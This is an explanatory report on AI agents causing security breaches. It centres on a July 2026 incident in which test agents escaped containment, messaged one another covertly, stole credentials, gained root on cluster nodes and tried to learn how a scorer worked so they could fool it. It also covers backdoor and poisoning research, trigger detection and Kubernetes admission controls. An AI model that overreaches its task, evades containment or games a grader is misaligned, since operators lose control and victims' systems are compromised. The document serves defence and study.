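# Preventing and detecting security breaches by AI agents: admission control, model vetting, data-flow monitoring and incident response

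## How AI agents cause security breaches, and what happened at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. While a chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, an agent also sends text to software that acts on it by running a program, editing a file, searching the web or sending a message. Companies give agents access to files, accounts and networks so that they can write code, handle customer requests and sort documents. This access can lead to a security breach, meaning unauthorised entry into a system or the passing of data to someone with no right to it.

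The model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. At the start of a task, the harness sends the model the user's instructions and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and its inputs, such as a file-reading tool and the name of a file. The harness performs the operation with whatever permissions the operator has set and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then makes another tool call or ends the task. A long task can run to thousands of rounds, and often nobody reads them as they happen.

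An agent's actions start as tool calls, so the harness can inspect each call and refuse it. But a single call can start a program, which can then open connections or start other programs without making separate requests to the harness. The results of tool calls are also a risk, because they arrive as text in the same stream as the user's instructions and a model has no reliable way to distinguish them.

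### Three routes to a breach

Prompt injection exploits that confusion. An attacker places text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling the reader to forward all invoices to an outside address. If the model treats the line as part of its task, it issues valid tool calls under the employee's own account, so the attacker doesn't need a password.

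An agent can also exceed its task without any attacker involved, by getting around an obstacle in a way its operator never meant to allow. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident describes a small case from training. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with full administrative rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Training then rewarded the result, which made such behaviour more likely in future.

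Finally, an attacker can run the agent. *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, an article by the security vendor Zero Hunt, describes a case reported by threat researchers at Sysdig, another security company. On 10 May 2026 an intruder got in through a flaw in a publicly reachable programming notebook. Sysdig believes an AI agent then took two cloud credentials, used them to obtain another key, and copied out a database, all in under an hour. Both companies sell defences, so the case is better evidence that such attacks occur than of how common they are.

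These causes can look identical to the victim. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had traced the agents, left open whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one. The actual cause was overreach, though that label is slightly too simple. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had been exchanging requests and assignments, and may have taken one another's messages for instructions. That resembles prompt injection, except that the messages came from other agents and no outsider had planned it.

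The remedy still depends on the cause. A company can train its own agents to stay within set limits and keep untrusted text away from them. It can't do either for agents that others run, so its only protection against them is the defences around its own systems.

### Containers, clusters, credentials and outbound access

Those systems are mostly shared infrastructure, where many programs run side by side. A workload is a program running there, together with what it needs. Engineers usually package it in a container, which bundles the program's files and settings and restricts the program's view of the machine. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel and isolates programs more strongly. "Sandbox" is a looser term for any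 environment built to confine a program.

Large services run on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system by software, usually Kubernetes. Each machine is a node, and Kubernetes runs containers on it in small units called pods. An intruder who controls one pod can see only what the program in it can see. Root access to a node, meaning unrestricted control of that machine, exposes every pod on it. A cluster administrator can start, change and read almost anything on every node.

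Moving from one level to the next often requires only a credential (a password, key or token that proves identity to a system), not a technical flaw. Software needs credentials too. A program that reads a database, for example, has to store the database's key somewhere, and anyone who reads that key can act as the program. Using access to one system to gain access to others is called lateral movement, and it usually relies on stolen credentials.

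Outbound access is a workload's ability to reach systems outside its own environment over a network. Blocking it entirely is safe but inconvenient, since programs need software packages and updates. OpenAI's test environment shows the common compromise. Its containers gave agents some combination of a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a package installer, depending on the task. The containers had to get packages through Artifactory, a storage service made by JFrog, which fetched software from outside for them. An agent in this kind of setup has no direct internet connection, but it can communicate with a service that has one.

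### When a defence can act

Prevention means stopping a harmful act from succeeding, detection means finding out that one is under way or has happened, and response means limiting the harm and restoring control. Each can use controls that act at different times.

Before an agent starts, its operator can vet the model by checking its origin, files and behaviour. The cluster can also apply admission control, an automatic check that accepts, alters or rejects a request to run something new. Once the agent is running, controls can still block its actions. The credential behind a tool call may not permit the operation, the destination may be missing from an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, programs or actions, with everything else refused), or a filter may reject the text of the request. Operators can also track data as it moves. Inside the agent, they can label data as secret or untrusted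 and enforce rules on where it may go, and on the network they can monitor what leaves, from where and in what quantity. After an alarm, responders stop workloads, revoke credentials, cut connections and rebuild machines.

The same control often helps both to prevent breaches and to detect them. A network gateway can block a connection, and its record of the refusal may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way out. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. The argument is stronger for agents than for human intruders, because hundreds of agents can try hundreds of paths at once and share whatever works. Keeping controls independent is difficult. Artifactory both supplied the agents with software and helped contain them, so a flaw in it also weakened their containment.

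### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified vulnerability to break into a target program and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI gives the following sequence of events, with times in UTC.

On 7 July the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after an interruption in which it repaired Artifactory, which agents had compromised earlier. It tested two models, the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained for persistence, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. On 8 July agents reached the public internet through Artifactory. They also began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory folder names, although each was supposed to work alone.

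The next day, the agents gained root access to a container outside the test environment. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, who had left an application open to the internet. From there, the agents could send requests that the test environment would have blocked.

The agents took two more days to get into Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets with programs called workers. At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset that an agent had built for this purpose made a worker return files from its own machine, including production credentials. At 16:07 the same day, agents used another flaw in the processing software to run commands on a worker.

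Before midnight the agents had root on a production node. Around midnight a stolen credential gave them administrator-equivalent access to a connected cluster, and early on 12 July they started a pod in another cluster with access to the underlying machine (Hugging Face tightened its admission controls afterwards). They went from the first command on a worker to high-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had gathered credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

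Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July an alarm, not the first, led OpenAI's staff to a separate break-in by agents at OpenAI itself. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. According to Willison (2026), who recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned from that reply that its own agents were responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

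### Scale

The victim's main record is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily breakdown in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a digest of the report by the IT company noze, shows that the pace was very uneven, with 1,135 actions on 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking around, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they got in.

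Those figures describe the attack as recorded at the Modal launching point, whose logs Hugging Face obtained and matched against its own. They leave out most of what happened inside OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened there. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

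The attack had also weakened considerably before Hugging Face ended it on 13 July. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all of the leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not establish what it was.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face thought the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. OpenAI's report likewise describes agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues instead believed the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

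Many ExploitGym tasks (30 to 40%, according to the benchmark's creators) are impossible because the specified vulnerability does not allow the required break-in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way, so they went to Hugging Face for clues about that scorer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so any of the agents could have submitted a calculated flag and passed.

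METR's account of the agents' motive deserves more weight than Hugging Face's, which was based only on the agents' actions. METR had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. METR acknowledges that this material was far too long for its team to read, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to search and summarise it, and those agents made errors. The two explanations are fairly close, since agents did download private benchmark files along the way.

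Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because it seemed useful to the group. This contradicts Forlini (2026), who suggested in July, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. A defence that relies on agents noticing that they are acting unethically or out of scope would therefore have failed here.

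### Damage, and where the accounts differ

The agents did limited harm for intruders with this much access. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, which, judging by their names and files, relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a closely related benchmark. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. Forlini notes that most of the recovered actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, observed that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a mode that only simulates the effect. The agents broke into one customer's container on Modal but did not compromise Modal's own platform.

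OpenAI's list is longer and includes agents running code on 41 production workers and downloading four private code repositories, besides the stolen credentials. Much of the difference comes from what each company counted, since source code and internal keys belong to Hugging Face and not its customers. The accounts of changes to code repositories are harder to reconcile. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its repositories, but OpenAI describes an agent that modified a private repository, proposed the change for review and triggered an automated build. The proposal was then closed and its branch deleted. Both accounts can be right if the review looked only at what remained afterwards.

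The two companies' timelines disagree too. Hugging Face says the first root-level command ran at the outside launching point at 04:01 on 9 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the same time. OpenAI says code first ran there at 08:30, with root access only at 11:34. Hugging Face's time looks more likely, because OpenAI's own timeline shows agents sharing complete instructions for that break-in at 03:32.

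Nobody outside OpenAI and Hugging Face has established the extent of the damage. METR examined the agents' motive, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of damage. CrowdStrike, a security firm, validated key findings for OpenAI, but the public account of what the agents accessed and took still relies on statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

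## Vetting a model before it runs as an agent

OpenAI built both of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so it knew where they came from. Most organisations get their models from someone else, so their vetting starts with where the model came from. The operator identifies who published the model and verifies the publisher's signature, scans the files for executable code, and then tests how the model behaves as an agent. If the results are acceptable, the operator records which version it has approved and for what role, and repeats the checks after every change.

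### Origin and signatures

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that many users run copies of a model that a third party has compressed, trained further or merged with another model, instead of the original release. These changes alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The original developer's reputation therefore doesn't carry over to the copy, and the operator needs to know who last changed it and what they started from.

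A digital signature helps answer the first of those questions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common standard for signing models. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The recipient recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. One manifest can cover the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, so nobody can swap one of them unnoticed. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model hub Kaggle has also adopted the standard, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

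A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. The standard allows publishers to issue their own certificates, so a signature from an unknown key provides little assurance, and operators must decide beforehand whose keys to trust. NVIDIA signs a model just before publication, so if an employee tampered with the weights earlier, the altered model would still get a valid signature. Files can also change after they arrive, so Zeng and colleagues want operators to keep checking them in storage.

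### Scanning the files

Loading a model can run code, depending on the file format. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data in a fixed layout, but Pickle, a general-purpose Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so a malicious Pickle file can take over a computer while the model is loading. The machine used for vetting faces the same risk and should hold no valuable credentials.

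The simplest precaution is to accept only model files in data-only formats, but Pickle, which can execute code when loaded, is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Most scanners for these files compare the functions a file imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones. Harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones, and PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Scanners also miss malicious files, because a file can reach a dangerous function without naming it. Another scanner, ModelScan, failed to flag any of the test files that Qin and colleagues built this way. Their own tool, DITTO, traces the loading instructions without executing the risky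 ones and judges what the file does with each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. They assembled that collection themselves, so DITTO may miss attacks they didn't think of.

Even a model file in a data format can be unsafe if the program that reads it has flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading tools advertised as secure, each of which let a crafted model file run code. The affected tools rebuild complete models, including their structure, from a description in the file. It is safer to load only the weights and to get the model's code separately from a source the operator trusts.

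A clean scan shows, at best, that loading the file won't run an attacker's code. It doesn't show what commands the model will later output for the harness to run. Those commands depend on billions of weights, none of which is an instruction a scanner could recognise. A correctly signed file with no code in it can still contain a model that outputs a malicious command, and the harness will run it.

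### Hidden triggers

An attacker can plant such behaviour on purpose. A model with a backdoor acts normally until it reads a certain cue, called the trigger, and then produces output the attacker chose. Further safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor, according to earlier work by Anthropic described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

An attacker can tamper with a model by planting poisoned documents among the web pages that developers collect for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, so larger datasets offer little protection.

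Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned pretraining data can plant a backdoor in an agent. They pretrained small models on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. In the most effective version, the poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing the word "anthropic" called for a command that downloads and runs a program. The finished agents were tested on requests containing such paths, with 32 attempts at each request. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued it. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general tests, so capability testing would not have exposed them. The trigger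 was an ordinary folder name that might already exist on the victim's machine, so the attacker would not have to plant anything there.

A publisher can also add a backdoor by training an existing model further. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built agents that worked normally until the system date reached 2026. After that, on at least 99.6% of requests, the agents made the tool call the user needed and added a second one that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. Their replies described only the legitimate work. The larger of the two altered models scored within a point of the original on average across 18 benchmarks. Anyone who tested it with a 2025 date would almost certainly have approved it.

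Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor without retraining the model, by editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. They chose neurons that normally do almost nothing. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the harmless ones. They tested it on recorded sessions rather than letting the agent act freely, so the success rate in real use could differ. But the method takes few enough resources that anyone who can write to the model's files could use it.

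### Finding a trigger without knowing it

Defenders don't know what the trigger is, so they look for side effects of the backdoor. Models tend to memorise some of their training data, especially poisoned examples, so Microsoft's scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of that data. It then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly each one distorts the model's attention and output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

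In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then compared the two on a wider set. The imitation fails where the suspect does something the harmless prompts never called for. One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but milder prompts on the subject also produced a larger mismatch than normal, so an investigator can get close to a trigger without guessing it exactly. When they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised training data, so a model that passes one scanner may still fail another.

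Editing a model's neurons leaves traces in its weights. A detector that Zeng and colleagues developed from such traces flagged 32 of 35 edited models, but also 3 of 31 clean ones. At those rates, if attackers had edited one in a thousand models on a model hub, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each edited model it found. The edited models in the test were also all variants of only three originals, altered by the same method.

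Zeng and colleagues also had two leading AI models inspect the files directly, with up to two hours for each. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but gave no verdict on almost all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of 103 clean models, but it also cleared 47 of 114 edited ones. For now, an alarm from any of these methods is a good reason to reject a model or investigate further, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

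### Testing behaviour

Behavioural tests can still measure how a model acts when no hidden trigger is involved. The two tendencies that matter most in an agent are obeying instructions planted in the material it reads and going beyond its task.

To test the first, the operator puts hostile instructions into emails, web pages or files, gives the agent realistic work that involves reading them, and counts how often it obeys those instructions. Published tests of this kind tend to be too easy. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that they mostly use attacks written by hand, although 14 of the 37 attack papers it reviewed used automated search to find more effective wording. In most benchmarks, the user's request also contains everything the agent needs, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore whatever it reads. Real agents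 often have to act on what they find, for example by following the setup steps in a project's configuration file. Wang and colleagues tried eight defences on tasks that included some of this kind, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. An operator should therefore test with its own tasks and with attacks adapted to its own agent, and count completed work as well as resisted attacks.

To test for overreach, the operator gives the agent some tasks that are very hard or impossible, leaves a forbidden shortcut within reach inside a contained environment, and counts how often the agent takes it. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model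 receives before the user's request) from its commercial products. With the commercial setup, the tendency to compromise other systems could fall more than 100-fold.

OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives few details. It names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. It gives the ratio but not the number of runs or the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many breaches remained. If 10% of runs led to a breach before the change, a 100-fold reduction would still leave a breach in one run in a thousand. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

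Even so, a difference this large means that the operator should test the model together with the harness, system prompt, tools and permissions it will have in use, and approve only that combination. A model that behaves well in its developer's product may behave far worse in a customer's bare harness, and testing the model alone can't predict either result. The improvement concerned overreach, so the operator can't assume that the same prompt will protect the agent from an attacker's instructions.

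### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without a breach. If the runs are independent and each has a chance p of a breach, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, this value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 3,000 clean runs, the breach rate could still be as high as 0.1%. An organisation that runs the agent 10,000 times a day could therefore have up to 10 breaches a day. To bring the limit down to one breach a year at that volume, it would need about 11 million clean test runs. A single breach in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 16 breaches a day. The same arithmetic applies to scanners. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

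The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but those at OpenAI were not, because the agents could communicate through the message board. Thousands of isolated runs would give no estimate of the risk from agents that can communicate. Similarly, repeating a few tasks many times shows little beyond how the agent handles those tasks.

Test runs must also resemble real use. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board and the attack on Hugging Face when their tasks were harder and they had more room to reason, so a test made up of short, solvable tasks would have underestimated the danger. In the extreme case, an agent has a hidden trigger, such as a date that no test includes. Its breach rate in testing can then be zero however many runs the operator adds, and the 3/n limit doesn't apply to breaches after that date.

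### Recording the approval and repeating the checks

The approval should identify the model by the hashes of its files and list the harness version, system prompt, tools and permissions used in the tests. It should also name the role the model is approved for, because a model approved to summarise documents has not been vetted for work with production credentials or for analysing an attacker's files after an incident. Admission control can then stop the cluster from starting anything that doesn't match the record.

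A new version of any listed part needs new tests. So does a compressed copy of an approved model, because compression changes the weights and the original signature no longer matches. Models that run on a provider's servers are harder to verify because the customer has no files to hash or scan. A draft specification by Sharif also warns that providers may substitute a weaker model without telling anyone. Customers can ask for a fixed version and rerun the same behavioural tests on a schedule, but these tests could easily miss a small change in behaviour.

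### Missing controls or faulty training?

Vetting would matter less if good containment could make up for a badly behaved model. Horatau, a security engineer, comes close to that view in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). He argues that OpenAI put agents trained to find and exploit flaws into an environment that nobody had designed for hostile code, with Artifactory as a shared route to the internet. Many agents logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw for the first message board, because they already had permission to write there. He points out that modern web browsers are built on the assumption that their sandboxes will eventually fail. He attributes most of what OpenAI presents as the models' capability to the combination of the models and their surroundings.

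OpenAI accepts that its security was inadequate, but it considers the incident as much a failure of alignment, in that the models did not act as their developer intended. It reviewed past training and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the runs that produced the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. OpenAI plans to add more examples of safe conduct to pretraining, discourage overreach during later training, and set thresholds at which it will intervene in a training run. It will also evaluate models it never intends to release, such as the one that led the attack.

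On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it knew about, but two days later the agents escaped again. Fixing individual flaws was not enough against models that kept looking for more, which supports OpenAI's case for better training. However, the agents could still reach Artifactory, which was still connected to the outside. Horatau objects to this design, so the incident doesn't show that proper isolation would have failed.

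OpenAI's evidence that training made the problem worse is stronger than its evidence that new training will fix it. Its most striking improvement, the 100-fold reduction, came from a different harness and prompt, which fits Horatau's point about surroundings. Most operators can't retrain the models they use, but they can choose one that rarely overreaches in their own tests and run it only in the setup they tested. At 10,000 runs a day, they should still expect some attempts to break out.

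## Admission control: deciding which workloads may start

An approval record has no effect unless something compares it with what runs. On a Kubernetes cluster, the API server can make that comparison. It receives every request to create, change or delete something in the cluster and can refuse a request before any container starts.

### The path of a request

When a company's scheduling software requests a pod in which an agent will work, the request lists the container images to run, the account the pod will act under, the storage it will mount and any special privileges. The API server first authenticates the sender, usually with a token or a certificate. It then checks whether the sender is authorised to take this kind of action on this kind of object in the namespace, a named compartment of the cluster that often holds the workloads of one team or application.

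Admission comes next, and the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36 divides it into two phases. Mutating controllers run first and may alter the request, for example by adding a CPU allowance that the sender left out. Validating controllers run second and can accept or reject the request but not change it. If any controller in either phase rejects the request, the process ends and the sender receives an error. If every check passes, the API server saves the pod's description in the cluster's database. Kubernetes picks a node and starts the containers only after that.

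Validation comes last, so it checks the request as altered by any mutating rules. SUSE's *Threat Model* includes an attacker who gets a mutating rule to turn an ordinary container into a privileged one. A validating rule against privileged containers would still reject the altered request.

Admission control checks a pod's settings, which authorisation doesn't. Authorisation depends on who is asking and for what type of object, so an account with the right to create pods is authorised to create a dangerous pod as well as a harmless one.

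### Rules for agent workloads

The most important rules isolate an agent's container from its host machine. A privileged container has almost as much power over its node as root. A container with the host's disk mounted can read other programs' credentials or change the node's files, and one on the host's network usually bypasses the network rules that apply to pods. NAVER Cloud rejects all of these on its machine-learning platform, along with containers that share the host's processes. Docker's *17,600 Actions*, which draws lessons from the July incident, also recommends rejecting privileged workloads and host mounts unless a workload explicitly needs them.

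These rules don't help if an agent exploits a flaw in the kernel it shares with other containers. For workloads that need stronger isolation, the Kubernetes security documentation suggests runtime classes, which can be set up to run a pod inside a virtual machine. An admission rule can require such a runtime class for every pod that runs agent-written code.

Other rules concern the container image. Red Hat's *11 kubernetes admission controller best practices for security* recommends admitting images only from approved registries, the stores that nodes download images from. An approved registry can still hold a tampered image, so the rule should also require a signature from a key the operator trusts. The rule should identify the image by its hash, because a publisher can point a label such as "v1" to a different image after the check.

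A rule that admits only vetted models is harder to write, because admission control can check only the request to start the workload. If the agent's program downloads the model's weights after starting, the request may not name a model. The operator can instead put the weights in a separate image, identified by its hash, and have the pod mount that image as a storage volume. However, ImagePolicyWebhook, an image check that comes with Kubernetes, ignores images mounted as volumes, so the operator needs another rule for them. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the request can at most name the version the agent is supposed to use.

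Every agent workload should also have a named owner, so that responders know whom to call. Senders can enter any name, so it is safer for a mutating controller to fill in the field from the sender's authenticated identity. Limits on memory, processor time and the number of pods stop a runaway agent from crowding out other programs, but they do less against an intruder. The agents at Hugging Face spread to eleven nodes, and a quota large enough for normal work could easily have allowed eleven small pods.

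### Built-in levels, written policies and external checkers

The simplest rules come with Kubernetes, whose Pod Security Standards define three levels. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" forbids the well-known routes from a container to its host, and "restricted" also makes containers run as an ordinary user without special system powers. An administrator chooses a level by labeling a namespace, and iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* points out that the API server does the checking itself, with no separate service to run. Kubernetes turns this check on by default, but unless the administrator sets a stricter default, it allows even privileged pods to start in a namespace without a label.

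The three levels don't cover registries, owners or models. For these, an administrator can write a policy as a short logical expression, which the API server evaluates for each request. Project Capsule's *Admission Policies*, for example, includes one that rejects pods configured to run on the machines controlling the cluster. Such an expression can compare an image's address with an allowlist, but it can't contact another service to verify a signature.

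An external checking service can do that. The API server sends it the request over the network and waits for a response. Kyverno is one such service, and CNCF's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026) describes it as widely used. Another is the Policy Controller from Sigstore, a project for signing software. In the setup described in Chainguard's *Disallowing Privileged Pods*, the Policy Controller rejects every image for which the administrator hasn't written a policy.

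A checker that runs as a network service can fail, so the administrator has to decide in advance whether to refuse or allow requests while it is down. Refusing them can stop all new pods from starting, possibly including the one that would restore the checker. Allowing them lets an intruder bypass the rule by crashing or overloading the checker. A slow checker causes the same problem. If the administrator has chosen to refuse requests, the API server also rejects them when the checker takes too long to answer, according to *Admission Controllers and Webhooks*.

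The sample ImagePolicyWebhook settings in the Kubernetes documentation allow images when the checker fails, while Project Capsule sets its sample policy to refuse. Refusal is better for namespaces that run agents, because an outage there usually only delays the start of some tasks. The ban on privileged containers should stay in the built-in checker, which runs inside the API server and doesn't depend on a network service.

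### A refused request and an accepted one

Suppose a team wants an agent to look for errors in a web service's logs, which are stored on the nodes' disks. A developer requests a privileged container with the host's whole disk mounted, to avoid trouble with file permissions. The API server authenticates the developer and confirms that the account may create pods in the namespace. But the namespace enforces the baseline level, which forbids both privileged containers and host mounts. The API server therefore rejects the request before any container starts and returns an error listing the violations.

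Besides dropping the privileged setting, the developer has to stop mounting the host's disk, because baseline forbids mounting any part of it, even read-only. The developer can get the logs to the agent another way, such as copying them to a separate storage volume. The table compares the original request with one that passes all the rules above.

| Setting | Refused request | Accepted request |
|---|---|---|
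| Privileged container | Yes | No |
| Storage | The host's whole disk | A read-only volume with copies of this service's logs |
| Network | The host's | The pod's own |
| Container image | Labelled "v1", from a public registry | Signed, from the company's registry, identified by hash |
| Model | Downloaded after the start | Approved weights, identified by hash |
| Owner | None | The web team |
| Memory and processor limits | None | Set |

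The baseline level covers the first three rows, and the others need written policies or an external checker. The logs may still contain a prompt injection, since outsiders can often influence what a web service records. An agent running under the second request that follows the injected instructions can read the logs of a single service and do whatever its account permits, but it doesn't control the machine.

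### What the rule would have changed at Hugging Face

The agents at Hugging Face made much the same request as the developer in the example. After entering a worker pod, they obtained the node's credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies them to each machine. Acting as the node, they requested tokens for the accounts of a storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the driver had the right to create pods anywhere in the cluster. According to noze's summary, the agents used that right at 19:53 on 11 July to start a privileged pod with the host's disk mounted. They became root on the node and spread to eleven nodes, using pods that replaced themselves when deleted.

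The driver's account had permission to create pods, so authorisation worked as configured. But Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had no admission policy against privileged pods or host mounts. Such a policy would have blocked only some of what the agents did once they could run code on a worker.

| Step | Would a ban on privileged pods and host mounts have blocked it? |
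|---|---|
| Reading the node's credentials from the metadata service | No, this request doesn't go through Kubernetes |
| Requesting tokens for the storage driver | No, the request is for a token, not a pod |
| Starting privileged pods and becoming root on eleven nodes | Yes, in every namespace the ban covers |
| Reading the cluster's stored secrets | No, reads skip admission |
| Joining the company's private network with a stolen key | No, this happens outside the cluster's API |
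| Using a stolen credential as administrator of other clusters | No, the credential was valid and the ban covers only pods |
| Forging identity tokens with a stolen signing key | No, the agents made these themselves |

The ban might still have prevented some of the later steps indirectly. One of the stored secrets held 136 keys, including the private-network key and the credential that gave administrator rights on other clusters. Delinea says the agents read it using both root access and the driver's tokens. Blocking the privileged pod would have kept those two keys from the agents if they needed root access, but it would have made little difference if the tokens were enough. Delinea, which sells products for managing credentials, sums up the intrusion as twelve steps, ten of them reads. That count exaggerates the role of reads, because it leaves out the privileged pod and includes several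 uses of stolen credentials.

In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale expects that a ban would have forced the agents to fall back on something with fewer privileges. He warns about ordinary containers running under an account that can read secrets or run commands in other pods. Such a pod breaks none of the baseline rules. Admission control could partly address this, since a written policy can restrict which accounts a pod may use, and admission control can also block requests to connect to a running pod. It can't stop an account from reading secrets, so the accounts themselves need narrower rights.

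A rule could also have restricted the token requests, because Kubernetes treats them as create operations. Recent versions limit which services a node may request tokens for, but trackr.live concludes that this would probably not have stopped the agents. The agents wanted tokens for the API server, and almost every pod already has one.

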